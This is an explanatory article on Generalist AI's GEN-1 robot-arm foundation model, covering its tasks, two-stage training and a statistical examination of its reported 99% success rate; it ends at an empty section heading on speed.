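# GEN-1, Generalist's robot foundation model: what it does, how it works and what its results show

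## What is GEN-1, and what did Generalist announce?

GEN-1 is an AI model that controls robot arms. It turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements in real time, so that a pair of arms can fold a cardboard box, pack a phone into its case or service a robot vacuum cleaner. The American company Generalist AI released it in early April 2026 as the successor to GEN-0. Generalist reported an average success rate of 99% on a small set of such tasks and argued that the model was good enough for commercial work.

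### Why loose objects defeat factory robots

Robots have done fast, repetitive factory work since the early 1960s. Much of their reliability comes from their orderly surroundings, as Generalist pointed out in its launch post, *GEN-1: Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery*. On a packaging line, for example, a fixture holds every flat cardboard blank in the same spot at the same angle, so a box-folding machine needs no camera. An engineer programs the gripper's path, and the machine repeats it all day.

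If the blank is no longer in a fixture but on a table, a few centimetres off and slightly turned, a robot following the same path closes its gripper on air. Engineers can add a camera, software that locates the blank and a planner that computes a new path. But *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, says that errors in one stage of such a pipeline feed into the next, and that the hand-written equations for physical contact leave too much out. These problems stay hidden on an orderly factory line but show up in a house.

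Cardboard makes the task harder because it bends. Robotics researchers have studied bendable objects less than rigid ones, largely because they are hard to perceive, model and control, according to *A Perspective on Open Challenges in Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026). In *RL-100* (2025), a study of robots that learn by trial and error, two arms had to fold a creased blank into a box from a random position and angle on a table. The edges can slip during a grasp, panels spring back after the robot presses them down, and the two hands get in each other's way. A small misalignment at the start can ruin the box several folds later, when the robot can no longer correct it.

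The alternative is to let a robot learn the job from examples. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) compares the effort both approaches took for grasping, cleaning and inserting parts. The conventional pipeline needed thousands of labelled images, tuning at every stage and new motion programs for each new task. The learned controller needed about 100 human demonstrations. It was also brittle, failing when an unrelated red plastic block was missing from the background and when a cable along the robot's arm was routed differently. Cropping the camera images to the work area avoided the first failure.

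A robot controller trained at one table tends to learn the details of that table as well as the task. Generalist first trains a model on a very wide variety of physical activity, then on the particular task.

### The vocabulary, on a cardboard box

Engineers call the learned controller in these examples a *policy*: the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, write it as a probability distribution:

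$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, such as camera views of a half-folded box and the positions of the arms, $l$ is an optional instruction such as "fold the box", and $a_{t+1:t+k}$ is a short sequence of the next $k$ movements. The robot makes those movements, takes a new observation and runs the policy again. This loop, which a fixed program lacks, lets the robot respond to changes. If a flap has sprung back, the new images show it standing up, and a good policy outputs movements to press it down.

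The *end effector* is the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the robot's arm. A pair of two-finger grippers is enough for folding boxes.

Many policies learn by imitating examples, which are commonly collected through *teleoperation*, where a person remotely guides the robot through a task repeatedly while a computer records the images and movements. Every hour of this data occupies a robot and an operator. Generalist argues that earlier general-purpose robot models needed enormous teleoperation datasets to exceed 90% success, and that these datasets are expensive and hard to enlarge.

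Generalist therefore trains the model in two stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage on broad data, before anyone has chosen a task. *Post-training* adapts the pretrained model to a task and a robot, in this case folding one type of box with one pair of arms. It includes *fine-tuning*, which continues the training on a small amount of task data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves from the results of its own attempts. An *embodied foundation model* is a large model that engineers pretrain on physical data in this way and can then adapt to many robot tasks.

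Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on recordings of people doing ordinary manual work, with no robot data. The people wore what Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes as "data hands", pincers that capture video and small hand movements. Generalist had collected more than half a million hours of these recordings by April 2026. When GEN-1 is first trained on robot recordings of box folding, it therefore has to adapt to the robot and the task at the same time.

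Two other terms come up often in this field. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, starts as a model pretrained on images and text, and engineers then add action outputs. The model can use what it learned from the web about boxes and flaps to control a robot. A *world model* predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. Given a picture of the half-folded box and a planned push on the left flap, it generates the frames that should follow. Engineers can use these predictions to compare possible movements before the robot moves, or to generate extra training data.

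Generalist calls GEN-1 neither a vision-language-action model (VLA) nor a world model. In *Beyond World Models* (2026), the company reports that it trained about 99% of the model's parameters from scratch, and it calls vision-language training a "helpful crutch" for a time when robotics had too little data. But the essay also mentions more than a year of experiments that combined ideas from VLAs and world models, so GEN-1 may well still contain a good deal of both.

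### The company and its models

Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded Generalist in 2024. Florence, the chief executive, had been a senior scientist at Google DeepMind. According to SiliconANGLE's *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence for robotics* (2026), he helped create PaLM-E and RT-2 there, two early models that applied language and vision models to robot control. Hou and colleagues count RT-2 among the pioneering vision-language-action models (VLAs), a label Generalist now declines. Zeng, the chief scientist, was Florence's colleague at Google, and Barry, the chief technology officer, came from the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

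Generalist released GEN-0 in November 2025. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described the model as pretrained on 270,000 hours of people and devices handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and argued that performance on later tasks rises predictably as the pretraining dataset grows. Generalist later said that GEN-0 did not perform well enough for commercial use.

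GEN-1 followed five months later, almost certainly on 2 April 2026. The launch post's original web address contained that date, and The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), which appeared on 3 April, placed the announcement on the previous day. SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026) put the debut on Friday, 3 April.

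In July 2026 Generalist widened the range of end effectors that GEN-1 can use. The examples in its *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* include five-fingered hands, power screwdrivers, tongs and a whisk. In August the company introduced GEN-1's successor, GEN-1.5, which can learn some short, simple tasks from a single example placed in its input. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model had been pretraining for more than eight months by then, so work on it had begun well before GEN-1 came out. At the start of December 2026, GEN-1.5 was still the newest model on Generalist's research page.

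Generalist compares its models to earlier language models. In April it compared GEN-0 with OpenAI's GPT-2, which showed promise but was hard to turn into products, and GEN-1 with GPT-3, which was good enough for some paid work such as advertising copy. In August it compared GEN-1.5 with GPT-3 as well, because GPT-3 also made learning from a few examples famous. Two generations share the same counterpart, so the analogy is loose. Generalist mainly takes from it the expectation that each new generation will handle harder tasks than the last.

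### What the announcement claimed

Generalist opens its launch post with three claims about GEN-1. The model succeeds 99% of the time on average at tasks where "previous models" managed 64%, it works about three times as fast as the "state of the art", and it needed just an hour of robot data per result.

Some of the announcement's wording is easy to misread. "Previous models" refers to Generalist's own models. The 64% is the average for GEN-0 after fine-tuning on the same tasks, so it doesn't measure what other companies' robots could do in April 2026. The speed claim is based on two tasks, box folding and phone packing, and further down the page Generalist words it more cautiously, as "up to ~3x faster". The hour of robot data is what GEN-1 needs for each task after pretraining, and it doesn't include the half million hours of human activity data, which the company collects once and uses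 for every task.

Generalist sums up the results as *mastery*, which it defines as the combination of reliability, speed and "improvisational intelligence". Reliability means doing the task correctly again and again, both in one long run and across different tasks and surroundings. Speed means how soon the task is finished, not how fast the motors turn. Improvisation means recovering from an unexpected situation with moves that no one demonstrated for that task. In an example from Forbes' *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (2026), a Generalist robot was stuffing plush toys into plastic bags when one toy snagged halfway. The robot took hold of the other side of the bag with its free arm, shook it until the toy slid down, and put the bag back on the conveyor belt.

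Generalist considers improvisation the part that robotics has lacked most, but admits that reliability and speed are easier to measure. The announcement gives success rates for reliability and completion times for speed, but only videos and descriptions of single episodes for improvisation. It gives no figure for how often GEN-1 recovers when something goes wrong, or for how much recovery a model must show to count as having mastered a task. The company is also inconsistent about how much GEN-1 has achieved. The first paragraph says GEN-1 crosses the threshold of "mastery of simple physical tasks", but a little later the announcement says it "can begin to master simple tasks" and shows "early signs" of mastery. The later wording fits the evidence better, and any fair summary of the claim should include the word "simple".

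Generalist writes in the post that it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model. It includes both the weights, which are the numerical values that training sets inside the network, and software that governs how the model runs on a live robot. The company credits this software with critical gains in performance. GEN-1 also differs from GEN-0 in its pretraining methods, dataset size, and use of reinforcement learning and human guidance. The rise from 64% to 99% is therefore the combined effect of many changes. GEN-1 as a whole works much better than GEN-0 on these tasks, but this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from more pretraining data, the factor Generalist stresses most.

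The post acknowledges that some of the tasks Generalist tried did not reach 99% success, though it neither lists them nor gives their scores. Some jobs would need a higher success rate than that, or more speed, before a robot could do them usefully. For example, at the reported 12.1 seconds per box, a robot folding continuously would get through almost 300 boxes an hour, and a 1% failure rate would spoil about three of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on who has to deal with the spoiled boxes. Generalist also warns that improvised behaviour can be a liability, because a robot arm's unplanned movements have physical consequences and may not be what the customer wanted.

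Generalist made GEN-1 available on the day of the announcement, but only to what it called early-access partners. Its post didn't include their names, but gave an email address for other companies that wanted to apply. By November 2026, Generalist was running a waitlist for wider access, and the model it offered was GEN-1.5.

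## What tasks does GEN-1 perform?

Generalist launched GEN-1 with videos of robots repeatedly doing six jobs without help: kitting car parts, folding T-shirts, servicing robot vacuums, packing blocks, folding boxes and packing phones. The company tries to test its models on work that somebody already pays for. In Automated's podcast interview *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), Barry explained that Generalist sets up a partner's task in its offices, sometimes with the partner's parts, and uses it as a benchmark. T-shirts are something of an exception, as Barry said the company took up clothes folding partly because everybody asked for it.

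### The six jobs

*Kitting* means gathering the parts an assembly worker will need and setting them out together. In car production, a kit may consist of one of each component, each in its own compartment of a container, according to *Kitting*, a page by the humanoid robot maker Apptronik. A mistake in the kit can hold up the assembly line later.

In one task, which GEN-1 performed for more than an hour, one gripper picks up a washer and puts it on a shelf, then the other gripper takes it from the shelf and puts it into a slot. Putting the washer on the shelf probably makes it easier to get the right grip. A washer goes into a tight slot only at the right angle, and two stiff fingers can't turn it the way a human hand can, so the easiest way to correct a bad grip is to put the washer down and pick it up again.

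Barry also described pushing a hose into a foam pad, apparently for the same kit. A hose bends when pushed, so the gripper's position alone doesn't determine where the far end will go. Barry told Automated that when he worked on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, his team never handled flexible materials because they didn't know how.

T-shirts are harder in this respect. Six numbers are enough to locate a rigid part on a table, three for position and three for orientation. A crumpled shirt can lie in countless ways, often with a sleeve or the hem hidden under other cloth, and the two arms have to produce the same neat fold each time. GEN-1 folded 86 shirts in a row. Generalist writes that the model also recovers when large, soft objects end up in very unexpected configurations. The company has published video of the folding but no written account of the steps.

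In the video profile *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI*, a robot running GEN-1 removes the pads from a robot vacuum and uses both hands to spin the rigid, bulky machine around while flipping it over. The robot has to pull each pad hard enough to detach it, but not so hard that the whole vacuum might come along too. The hands have to coordinate during the flip, because a mistake by one disturbs the other's grip. A member of the Generalist team says in the profile that nobody would really try to program this job in the traditional way.

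Packing blocks is probably the easiest of the six tasks. *What Is Generalist Up To?*, from the newsletter This Week in Robotic Learning, describes it as pick and place, a standard robotics exercise in which a robot picks up an object and puts it down somewhere else. Blocks keep their shape and are easy to grip. GEN-1 packed more than 1,800 of them in a row, the highest count in the announcement.

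The box task starts from flat cardboard, whose springy panels and slipping edges make folding hard for any robot. Generalist named two further difficulties in its *Research Preview*, an earlier set of demonstrations in which a robot folded a box, coiled a bicycle lock chain into it and closed the lid. To close the lid, the robot had to line up flaps on both sides at once, each to within millimetres. The arm was also strong enough to crush the box at any time, so the policy had to control how hard it pushed as well as where. GEN-1's run of more than 200 boxes involved only folding, with nothing to pack.

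In the phone-packing task, GEN-1 put a phone into a case more than 100 times in a row. Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* gives more detail on a similar task from March 2026, in which GEN-0 packed phones into boxes. It explains that the parts of the box fit together tightly, so the movements have to be precise, and that the paper and cardboard pieces crumple easily, so the forces have to be precise too. A robot can often get a part into a tight space by pressing harder, but here that would ruin the packaging.

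### Arms off the shelf, grippers made in-house

Most of these tasks need only what Barry calls "two arms at a desk". Generalist buys the arms from other companies. Barry reasons that such arms are good enough, because people can already do delicate work with them by teleoperation, and that robots lack a good enough controller.

Generalist builds its own grippers because it could not find any that matched its data hands closely enough. What the model learns from human recordings transfers more easily when the person and the robot use similar devices. The gripper only opens and closes, so it has one *degree of freedom*, or independent way to move, while a human hand has more than twenty. Samantha Castellanos, Generalist's founding mechanical engineer, defended the simple design in an interview with Mitchell (2026), in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning*. She argued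 that a factory can't have its line stop every five minutes because of a gripper, and that a worker can swap one of these fingers in about two minutes.

The model can work with different makes of arm. *Research Preview* shows Flexiv's Rizon 4, which has seven joints, and Universal Robots' UR5, which has six. A seven-joint arm can move its elbow while holding its gripper still, so the same hand movement can require quite different joint movements on the two arms. Even so, an early Generalist model sorted screws and other fasteners on UR5 arms without any training data from those arms. Barry reports that Generalist has also shown the iiwa, an arm from the German manufacturer KUKA, and a couple of "semi-humanoids".

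The Chinese manufacturer Elite Robots (2026) announced in July that its arms had supported data collection and testing for GEN-1, and it linked them to the long runs with blocks and boxes. Generalist's launch post doesn't name the make of arm in those videos. The collaboration is plausible, but the release is a supplier's advertisement, and its performance figures come from Generalist's post, so they aren't independent evidence. The release also misdescribes the packing of blocks as "block stackings".

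### Live at GTC and Automate

Generalist gave its first public demonstration in March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose. It used GEN-0, since GEN-1 came out two weeks later. Universal Robots (2026) had announced that two of its UR7e arms would package smartphones at its booth. The arms stood on a wheeled base from MiR, a sister company of Universal Robots, and a frame from Vention held everything together. These parts had never been combined before, and Generalist's engineers had only a few days with the assembled system before the show.

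The robot packed phones throughout the opening hours. Florence told Wessling (2026, *3 robotics trends from NVIDIA GTC 2026*) that it ran live for four days. Generalist used no data from the exhibition hall, and its staff brought out a hockey stick to disturb the robot and show that it could carry on. A live run is useful evidence because the company can't edit out the failures. But Generalist published no count of phones packed or failed attempts, so the run shows that the system could work for days in an unfamiliar hall, but not how reliably it worked.

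GEN-1 was shown in June at Automate, a trade show in Chicago. Mitchell, a robotics investor who writes for The Robot Report, describes two demonstrations in different parts of the hall, one with Universal Robots arms folding cardboard boxes and the other with Flexiv arms working on robot vacuums. Teradyne Robotics, the group that includes Universal Robots, identified the arm at its own booth as the UR12e. Both tasks had appeared in the April videos. Generalist says visitors were most impressed by how the robots recovered when something went wrong.

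### Screwdrivers, tongs and a change of hand

All six long runs use hands that grasp objects. In July 2026, Generalist showed GEN-1 using end effectors that work in other ways. One robot tightens four bolts with a power screwdriver, another lifts eggs into a pot of water with tongs, and a third mixes baking ingredients with a whisk. The demonstrations also include five-fingered hands, a tape dispenser, a vegetable peeler, and extra-wide hands with thin, flat fingers for moving boxes.

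Each of these tools requires the policy to control the robot differently. Tongs are springy, so the robot has to approach an egg differently than it would with stiff fingers. With a tape dispenser, it has to keep the tape taut while placing it accurately. A scraper presses along a surface instead of closing around an object, and a peeler has to follow a set path with steady force. Generalist expects a single model to handle all these tools because its pretraining data includes about 9,000 variations of tools, printed parts and modified grippers. It also reasons that friction and contact follow the same physics regardless of the hand.

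To measure how unfamiliar each new tool was, Generalist compared the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_0$$

Here $W_0$ stands for the pretrained model's weights and $W_{\mathrm{ft}}$ for the weights after fine-tuning on the tool. Relative to the original weights, the change ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and it was larger for the power screwdriver than for the tongs. Fine-tuning on the whisk changed the part of the network that processes sensor data much more than fine-tuning on the peeler did. Generalist suspects this is because the whisk's thin wires are hard to make out in the camera images, and it suggests collecting more data with thin, wiry tools.

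The total change in the weights is harder to interpret than Generalist suggests, because weights tend to change more the longer training goes on, and the tools did not all get the same training. Castellanos told Mitchell that the screwdriver failed at first because she hadn't trained the model for long enough, and that it worked after more steps. The amount of human data also varied, from two hours for the peeler to about 80 hours for the tool that needed the most. Some of the large change for the screwdriver may therefore come from longer training rather than from how unfamiliar the tool was.

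The tool videos also provide much less evidence of reliability than the April runs. Castellanos said that the robot could use the tape dispenser up to ten times in a row, compared with more than 200 times for folding a box. That is respectable for an action that takes about a second and a policy that had very little robot data, but a packing line would need far more consecutive successes.

Generalist then swapped the robot's hand for a different one in the middle of a task and let GEN-1 continue with the same weights. The robot kept working towards the same goal, but took a new path and made contact in a new way. Generalist attributes this to training the model on a mixture of hands. A policy trained with only one gripper could learn a fixed set of movements and ignore what the gripper looks like. When the data includes many hands, the right movement depends on which one is attached, so the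 model has to learn to use the camera's view of it.

This is a good test of that explanation, because a policy that had only memorised movements for the first tool would probably fail after the swap. But Generalist presents it as a video and doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. A person also chose and attached the new tool. Factories already have automatic tool changers, but knowing when to switch tools and which one to pick would be a further ability, which Generalist wants its models to have.

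### Short jobs on a table

This Week in Robotic Learning, a newsletter, says its writer knows of no other model with such a range of simple, dexterous tasks, but also notes that none of them is very complex. Kitting is the longest task, with several different parts to handle in one cycle. In the other five, the robot finishes an item quickly and starts again with another of the same kind. This repetition makes the work easier in one way, because a slightly crooked fold in one box does not affect the next.

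GEN-1's six runs don't test longer jobs such as clearing up a kitchen, where a robot would have to find things, carry them to different places, and do some steps before others. Neither do GEN-1.5's one-example tasks, such as opening zippers and jars. If a longer job consisted of twenty steps in a row, each with a 99% chance of success and no way to recover from a failure, the robot would complete it only about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$).

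The robots in the six runs also stay in one place. At GTC the arms stood on a base that could drive, but the task was to pack phones at a booth. Barry told Automated that this was a choice. He argued that robots can already get around well but are much less useful than they could be because they can hardly handle anything when they arrive. Generalist has run its models on wheeled robots, and Barry's impression was that the movement made little difference. The company has posted one video of a small semi-humanoid moving around and doing tasks, but as of August 2026 it had not run its models on a full humanoid. Castellanos thought a mobile robot was feasible, but engineers would first have to fit Generalist's own computer, which runs the models, on board.

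## What does the 99% success rate mean?

GEN-1's 99% success rate is an average over three of its six jobs: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. For each of these three, Generalist published success rates for GEN-1, GEN-0 and a *from-scratch baseline*, a version of GEN-0 trained only on the task data, with no pretraining.

| Task | From-scratch baseline | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
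| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Generalist's average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist doesn't name the tasks behind its averages, but averaging the results for these three tasks gives the same figures in every case. The baseline column averages $(2+13+42)/3 = 19$, and the GEN-0 column averages $(50+81+62)/3 \approx 64$. Generalist gives no success rates for T-shirts, blocks or car-part kits, so the evidence for each of those jobs is one long run.

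The first two columns show that pretraining added 68 percentage points on boxes and 48 on vacuums, but only 20 on phones. The difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is harder to interpret because so much changed between the two systems.

The GEN-0 in the table is also the version from November 2025. Generalist had improved the model by the time it packed phones at GTC in March 2026 (the launch post says March 2025, apparently by mistake), but gives no success rate for the improved version. That version packed phones live for four days, so its rate was probably above 62%, in which case part of the jump to 99% came before GEN-1.

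### What a long run can prove

Generalist also filmed GEN-1 doing each job repeatedly without *intervention*, meaning that nobody helped or reset the robot. The table lists these runs with two calculations that assume, for now, that every item in a run came out right.

| Job | Length of run | 95% lower bound on the success rate | Chance of such a run at a true 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% | 42% |
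| Packing phones | 100+ | 97.0% | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200+ | 98.5% | 13% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200+ | 98.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800+ | 99.8% | about 1 in 70 million |
| Kitting car parts | over an hour | no count | no count |

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ each time, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, it succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. The lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

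$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a policy succeeds $n$ times in a row, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is about $1 - 3/n$ when $n$ is large. A policy with a success rate below the bound would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. After 200 straight successes, the failure rate could still be about 1.5%.

Only the block run is long enough to show, on its own, a success rate of at least 99%. That takes 299 successes in a row, or 473 attempts with one failure. The box and vacuum runs are consistent with a true rate of 99%, but also with 98.5%. The 99% figure is almost certainly too low for blocks. GEN-1 probably fails on fewer than one block in 600, though that is less surprising because this is the easiest of the six jobs.

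The runs leave little doubt that GEN-1 is much more reliable than GEN-0. A policy that folds 81% of boxes correctly has practically no chance of folding 200 in a row. It is still uncertain where GEN-1's success rate falls between roughly 97% and 99%, and the estimate depends on which run is used.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate such bounds for robot policies. It advises fixing the number of attempts and the starting conditions before testing. If testers keep going until they have seen enough good results, the bound no longer holds. Generalist doesn't say whether each video shows the first long run it tried or the best of many.

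It is possible to estimate how much picking the best run could help. The average number of attempts before a policy completes its first streak of $n$ successes is

$$\frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p}$$

To fold 200 boxes in a row, a 99% policy would need about 650 attempts on average, and a 98% policy about 2,800. At GEN-1's 12 seconds per box, 2,800 attempts take nine or ten hours, so a company with a 98% policy could easily film such a streak in a couple of days. A 95% policy would need more than half a million attempts. Picking the best run could therefore make GEN-1 look about a percentage point better than it is, but it couldn't make a mediocre policy look excellent. Selection matters even less for the blocks, since a 99% policy would have to pack billions of them to get 1,800 in a row.

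The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a bound from one long run applies only to conditions like those in that run. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements. Overall, the policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both mostly failed from one arrangement but succeeded every time from three others, so a long run from only those three could have looked perfect.

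They then repeated some of the tests after somebody had reorganised the lab. One policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the arrangements now failed in all eight attempts. GEN-1's pretraining is meant to make it less sensitive to such changes, and may well do so. But 200 boxes in one session, probably from the same batch of cardboard, are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a customer's factory than 200 boxes spread over several sites and weeks would be.

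### A run without intervention can include failures

A robot can make a mistake without anyone having to step in. It might lose its grip on a washer, put it down, pick it up again and still complete the kit correctly. It might also fold a box with one flap sticking out and go on to the next, even though the box may be useless. Both would fit Generalist's phrase "without intervention", and Generalist doesn't say in its launch post whether anyone inspected the finished items. Elite Robots called the block and box runs "flawless" in its press release, but Generalist doesn't use that word in its post.

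A robot can fail often and still need few human interventions. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), discusses an automated testing system called AutoEval. One AutoEval station ran about 850 attempts at drawer tasks in 24 hours, with three human interventions. A learned policy reset the scene between attempts, so the robot could fail at the task and carry on without help. The low number of interventions shows that the station ran smoothly, but it doesn't show how often the robot opened or closed the drawer.

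Retries raise a similar problem for the success rates. Gao and colleagues note that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as a 90% success rate on the first attempt, and they recommend that researchers record retries and human help separately. Generalist doesn't say how it counted retries. It regards recovery from mistakes as one of GEN-1's main strengths, so it probably counted a box that needed a second grasp as a success. A customer would probably do the same, as long as the extra grasp didn't dent the box or take too long.

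"Success" also needs a definition, and people can disagree about simple cases. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went into the sink, but the robot then paused over the table and tipped the cup over as it put it down. Two called the attempt a failure and one called it a success.

Time limits can also change the success rate. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that robot policies were unexpectedly better at turning a mug the right way up on real robots than in simulation. The simulator ended every attempt at a fixed time, while a human operator decided when to stop the real robot. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to a level similar to that in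 simulation.

The Toyota team also had a second group of people check about 27% of its real-world attempts. Their judgments of whether the robot had succeeded differed from the original scoring by 2.31%. That difference matters little for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it is more than twice GEN-1's reported failure rate. At a 99% success rate, a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could therefore change the result more than another round of training would.

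### Ninety-nine per cent over ten steps

The difference between 64% and 99% grows quickly when a job has several steps and each depends on the one before. The chance of finishing the whole job is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{job}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{step } i \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

At GEN-1's 99% success rate per step, a robot would finish a ten-step job about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). At GEN-0's 64%, it would finish about 1% of the time ($0.64^{10} \approx 0.01$).

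An uncertainty of two points in the success rate hardly matters for a single box, but it also compounds over a longer job and can decide whether that job is practical. If the true rate is 98.5% (the lower bound from the box run), the ten-step job succeeds 86% of the time. If it is 97% (the lower bound from the phone run), the job succeeds 74% of the time.

To complete a ten-step job 99% of the time, a robot must succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time. GEN-1 may already be close to this within a single task, because folding a box takes several movements in a row. Either the individual movements succeed far more than 99% of the time, or the model corrects most of its mistakes before they spoil the box.

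A robot that can correct its mistakes, for example by putting a washer down and starting again, has a much better chance of finishing a long job than its first-try success rate suggests. Suppose that the robot notices every failed step and can try it once more with the same chance of success. A step with a 64% chance of success on each try then succeeds 87% of the time, because it fails only if both tries fail ($1 - 0.36^2 \approx 0.87$). The ten-step job succeeds 25% of the time instead of 1%. If each try has a 99% chance of success, the job succeeds 99.9% of the time. Real retries rarely work this well, since the first failure may have torn the cardboard or pushed a part out of reach.

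### The attempts that Generalist didn't report

The launch post doesn't give the number of attempts behind any of its success rates. If Generalist scored every attempt as a success or a failure and rounded to whole percentages, the baseline's 2% on vacuums required at least 41 attempts, since one success in 40 would round to 3%. Each 99% would have required at least 67, since one failure in 66 would round to 98%. But Generalist also uses "exceeds 99%" and "99%+" in the post, so the three 99% figures may be a cautious way to report tests with no failures, which could have had fewer attempts.

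The precision of the 99% figure depends on the number of attempts. With one failure in 100 attempts, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 95.3%, so the true failure rate could be almost five times the reported 1%. With ten failures in 1,000 attempts, the lower bound would be above 98%.

A larger gap is that Generalist's launch post doesn't say how many of the tasks the company tried fell short of 99%, though some did. The newsletter This Week in Robotic Learning asked whether the share of tasks that reached 99% was itself 99%, or closer to 50% or 20%. It also asked whether Generalist had tried longer and more complex tasks and, if so, whether those came close to 99% or fell far short. The launch post doesn't answer that either.

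Leaving out the weaker tasks can distort the results in two ways. The first is that the remaining tasks may have scored well by luck. Suppose a company tests its model 100 times on each of 15 tasks, and the true success rate is 97% on all of them. About three tasks will score 99% or better by chance, and the company could publish just those three. Luck doesn't explain GEN-1's results on boxes and vacuums well, because a policy with a 97% success rate would complete a run of 200 without failure only about once in 440 runs. It is a little more plausible for phones, where the run was about half as long.

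The other distortion matters more and doesn't depend on luck. Models are better at some tasks than others, and a company naturally shows the ones that went well. GEN-1 may succeed 99% of the time on boxes, vacuums and phones, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on a new customer's task. To judge that, the customer would need to know how many tasks Generalist tried, how it chose them and how many reached 99%. If eight out of ten did, GEN-1 would be close to a general tool for short tabletop work, but if only three out of thirty did, the customer should expect a lower success rate.

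### How other researchers test robot policies

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers write a detailed definition of success before testing and have someone else score the attempts. They also recommend reporting the number of attempts as well as the percentages, describing the starting conditions and common failures, and including a statistical analysis. To compare two policies, researchers should alternate between them in the same session without telling the scorer which is which. Generalist ran blind comparisons of this kind for GEN-0, but in its GEN-1 post it doesn't explain how it carried out the tests, beyond calling the comparisons with GEN-0 "apples-to-apples".

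One of their examples shows why a description of failures is useful. A policy for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, which makes it look almost worthless. But it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, then failed to lift the pancake in 18 attempts, so an engineer would know what to fix. A single difficult step, such as flipping the vacuum, could also have caused most of the failures behind GEN-0's 50% success rate on vacuums. For GEN-1, a buyer would want to know whether the 1% of attempts that fail leave a scratched phone or just one that needs a push.

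The Toyota team followed most of this advice. They ran each policy 50 times on each real-world task under each set of conditions, 1,800 attempts in total. For every starting arrangement, they ran all the policies one after another in random order, and the scorer didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. An operator put the objects back in the same places each time by matching the live camera image to a transparent picture of the original scene. Scorers also answered yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task, so attempts that failed late got partial credit.

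Even 50 attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Barreiros and colleagues, the Toyota team, calculate on their project page that the confidence interval from 50 attempts is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. GEN-1's lead over GEN-0 is still convincing by this standard, because it is large on all three tasks and the long runs support it. But 50 attempts couldn't distinguish a policy that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 96% of the time.

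The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. It cautions that absolute success rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the task, which researchers can easily change, for example by varying the starting positions more or less. Generalist wanted to show that a robot could do a job well enough for someone to pay for it, and for that purpose the success rate on a realistic task is the right thing to measure. But the 99% still depends on how much the boxes, phones and vacuums varied at the start of each attempt. The videos give some impression of this variation, but Generalist hasn't published a description of it.

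In April 2026, the month GEN-1 launched, the Toyota team also released the raw data behind its study. For most of the success rates, the files list every attempt as a success or a failure, so anyone can recalculate those rates. A similar list for GEN-1's three tasks would fit on a page or two and answer most of the questions about the number of attempts.

Robotics papers often leave out such details. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that many report a success rate with little or no information about the number of attempts or the definition of success, and Vincent and colleagues note that fewer than 50 attempts are common. GEN-1's long runs included more attempts than that, though they were not necessarily better documented. Researchers from the Toyota Research Institute worked on all three papers on better testing, so the standard in those papers is more one group's recommendation than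 the whole field's practice. Generalist's reporting became somewhat fuller in August, when it gave GEN-1.5's results as averages over ten tasks, with standard deviations.

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Generalist appears to have published a test of GEN-1's success rate. The Robot Report attributes the figures to the company, and the public demonstration at Automate did not include a count of failures. A customer with early access could run a useful test in about an hour, because each box takes 12.1 seconds to fold and 299 successes in a row would establish a 99% rate.

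## How much faster is GEN-1, and why?

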